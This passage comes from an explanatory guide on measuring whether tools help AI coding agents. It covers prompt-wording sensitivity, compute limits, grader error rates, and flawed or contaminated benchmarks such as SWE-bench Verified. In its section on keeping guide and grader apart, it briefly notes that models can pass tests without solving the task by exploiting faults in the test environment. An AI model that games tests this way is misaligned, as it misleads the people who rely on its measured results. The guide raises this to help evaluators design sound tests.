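Testing a tool with a single prompt can mislead, even across thousands of tasks. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, October 2026) tested six open models on the same questions in five wordings. It counted a pair of models as reversing if one led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. With tools, four of the 15 pairs reversed on molecules, four on written music and two on mathematics, while none reversed when the models reasoned without tools.

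On the molecule questions, accuracy varied mainly because the wording affected whether a model called the tool. Qwen3-8B was asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule and could call a program to do it. Under four of the five wordings, it called the program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in text and got the answer wrong. On questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every attempt under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. Models tended to call tools least when the wording asked for the answer alone.

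These tools raised accuracy most where a program could answer the question outright. The music questions show the same pattern. The program for counting bars was right 99% of the time, and models answered more accurately with it. But the program for identifying the key was right only 63% of the time, and models scored 4 to 10 points lower on those questions than when they answered directly without tools.

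Wording made much less difference when the researchers put the program's report directly in the prompt. Using the models' native tool-calling interface also removed the detectable extra sensitivity to wording on molecule questions for the three models tested, but it didn't do so consistently for tables and mathematics.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski advise evaluators to test several wordings and to report both each model's accuracy and how often it calls the tool. They also recommend running the same wordings with the tool's report already in the prompt. Their other recommendations are to state which interface the models used and how often the models ran out of tokens or calls. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators should check whether the method of reading off the answer changes the result.

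Using only one wording often did little practical harm. Choosing the best model under one wording and then using it under the others lost about three points of accuracy in music and less than one elsewhere. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so leading models may be more consistent.

### The machine the agent runs on

The computer an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

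Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and any change in the score was within the noise. Resources beyond that let the agent use methods that had been impossible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries. Under a tight limit, the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution, while models that wrote the mathematics themselves could continue.

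Memory limits can distort comparisons of agents with and without a tool, because a test suite or a large library needs memory. A tight limit can make a test runner look useless, and giving a larger machine only to the agent with the tool can make the tool look better than it is. Both agents should have the same limits and ideally run at the same time. Lin and colleagues ran all the conditions for each issue simultaneously on identical hardware. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than three points on public leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and match.

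### Keeping the guide and the grader apart

The check that guides a model shouldn't also be used to grade it, because the share of outputs that pass will almost certainly rise whether or not more of them are correct. The earlier examples with linters and repeated attempts showed this. Models can also pass tests without solving the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the test environment.

Held-out tests, which the agent can neither see nor run, remove most of this problem. They still make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the measured gain. As in the section on test runners, let *t* be the share of correct patches that pass the tests and *f* the share of wrong patches that pass. If the true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same with and without the tool, it follows that:

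**measured gain = (*t* − *f*) × true gain**

If a grader marks a fraction *t* = 0.9 of correct answers and *f* = 0.2 of wrong answers as correct, a true gain of five points appears as 3.5. When these error rates are the same with and without the tool, they make a useful tool look less useful and a harmful one look less harmful.

Grading errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous because they can raise the measured score when accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose that 60% of patches are correct with or without the tool, but the tool raises the share of wrong patches that pass the tests from 10% to 20%. The measured score rises by four points, although no more patches are correct. This could happen if the tool gives the agent access to tests that resemble the grading tests.

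Human reviewers can catch errors that tests miss, provided they don't know which patches came from the agent with the tool. But reviewers disagree, as the security experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study often did, so a study should use more than one and report how often they agree.

Language models are cheaper judges than people, but their errors may favour one condition. For example, a linter might make wrong code tidier, and so make a model judge more likely to accept it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some evidence of what model reviewers miss. It describes an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro in which Codex-based agents inspected suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decisions. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, compared with 27.4% for the agents and the researcher.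 The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents and researcher in 4.1%.

A team that uses a model as judge should have people grade a random sample of its verdicts from each condition. The team should calculate the judge's error rate separately for each sample, because an overall rate would hide a bias towards one condition.

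### Flawed and familiar benchmark tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

Faulty grading is one reason that added tools can show little benefit. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the 500-task benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is unknown but probably lower, because o3 solved them reliably. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. A linter or the project's existing tests can't reveal the missing name, so these tools have little chance of improving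 the score on such tasks.

The other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on the benchmark's tasks or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

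Such memories help the model both with and without the tool, so contamination doesn't automatically favour the tool. But it raises the baseline, which leaves fewer errors for the tool to fix. This strengthens the earlier doubt about Lin and colleagues' results, because the model they tested in Codex was GPT-5.2.

The news site The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in criticizing the benchmark, since contamination can make rival models look better. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model too, and anyone can inspect the examples of faulty tests.

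OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, when it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. It now calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. The problems with these benchmarks are another reason for a team to use recent issues from its own projects, as in the linter example, though someone still has to check that the tests accept correct solutions.

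Evaluators also need to account for tasks that fail to run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a tool causes extra crashes, leaving out the crashed tasks hides some of the failures it caused.

### What to report

A report on a tool's effect should state:

- the model, harness, tool and prompts in each condition, including how the evaluator chose the no-tool prompt
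- where the tasks came from, when they became public, and how many failed to run
- the number of runs per task, and the limits on memory, time, tokens and calls
- the number of repairs and breaks, with a confidence interval for the net gain
- the margin, set in advance, behind any claim that the tool makes no difference
- how often the model called the tool, and whether the result holds under other wordings
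- who or what graded the output, whether the agent had access to the grading tests, and how often the grader was wrong in each condition
- the cost with and without the tool
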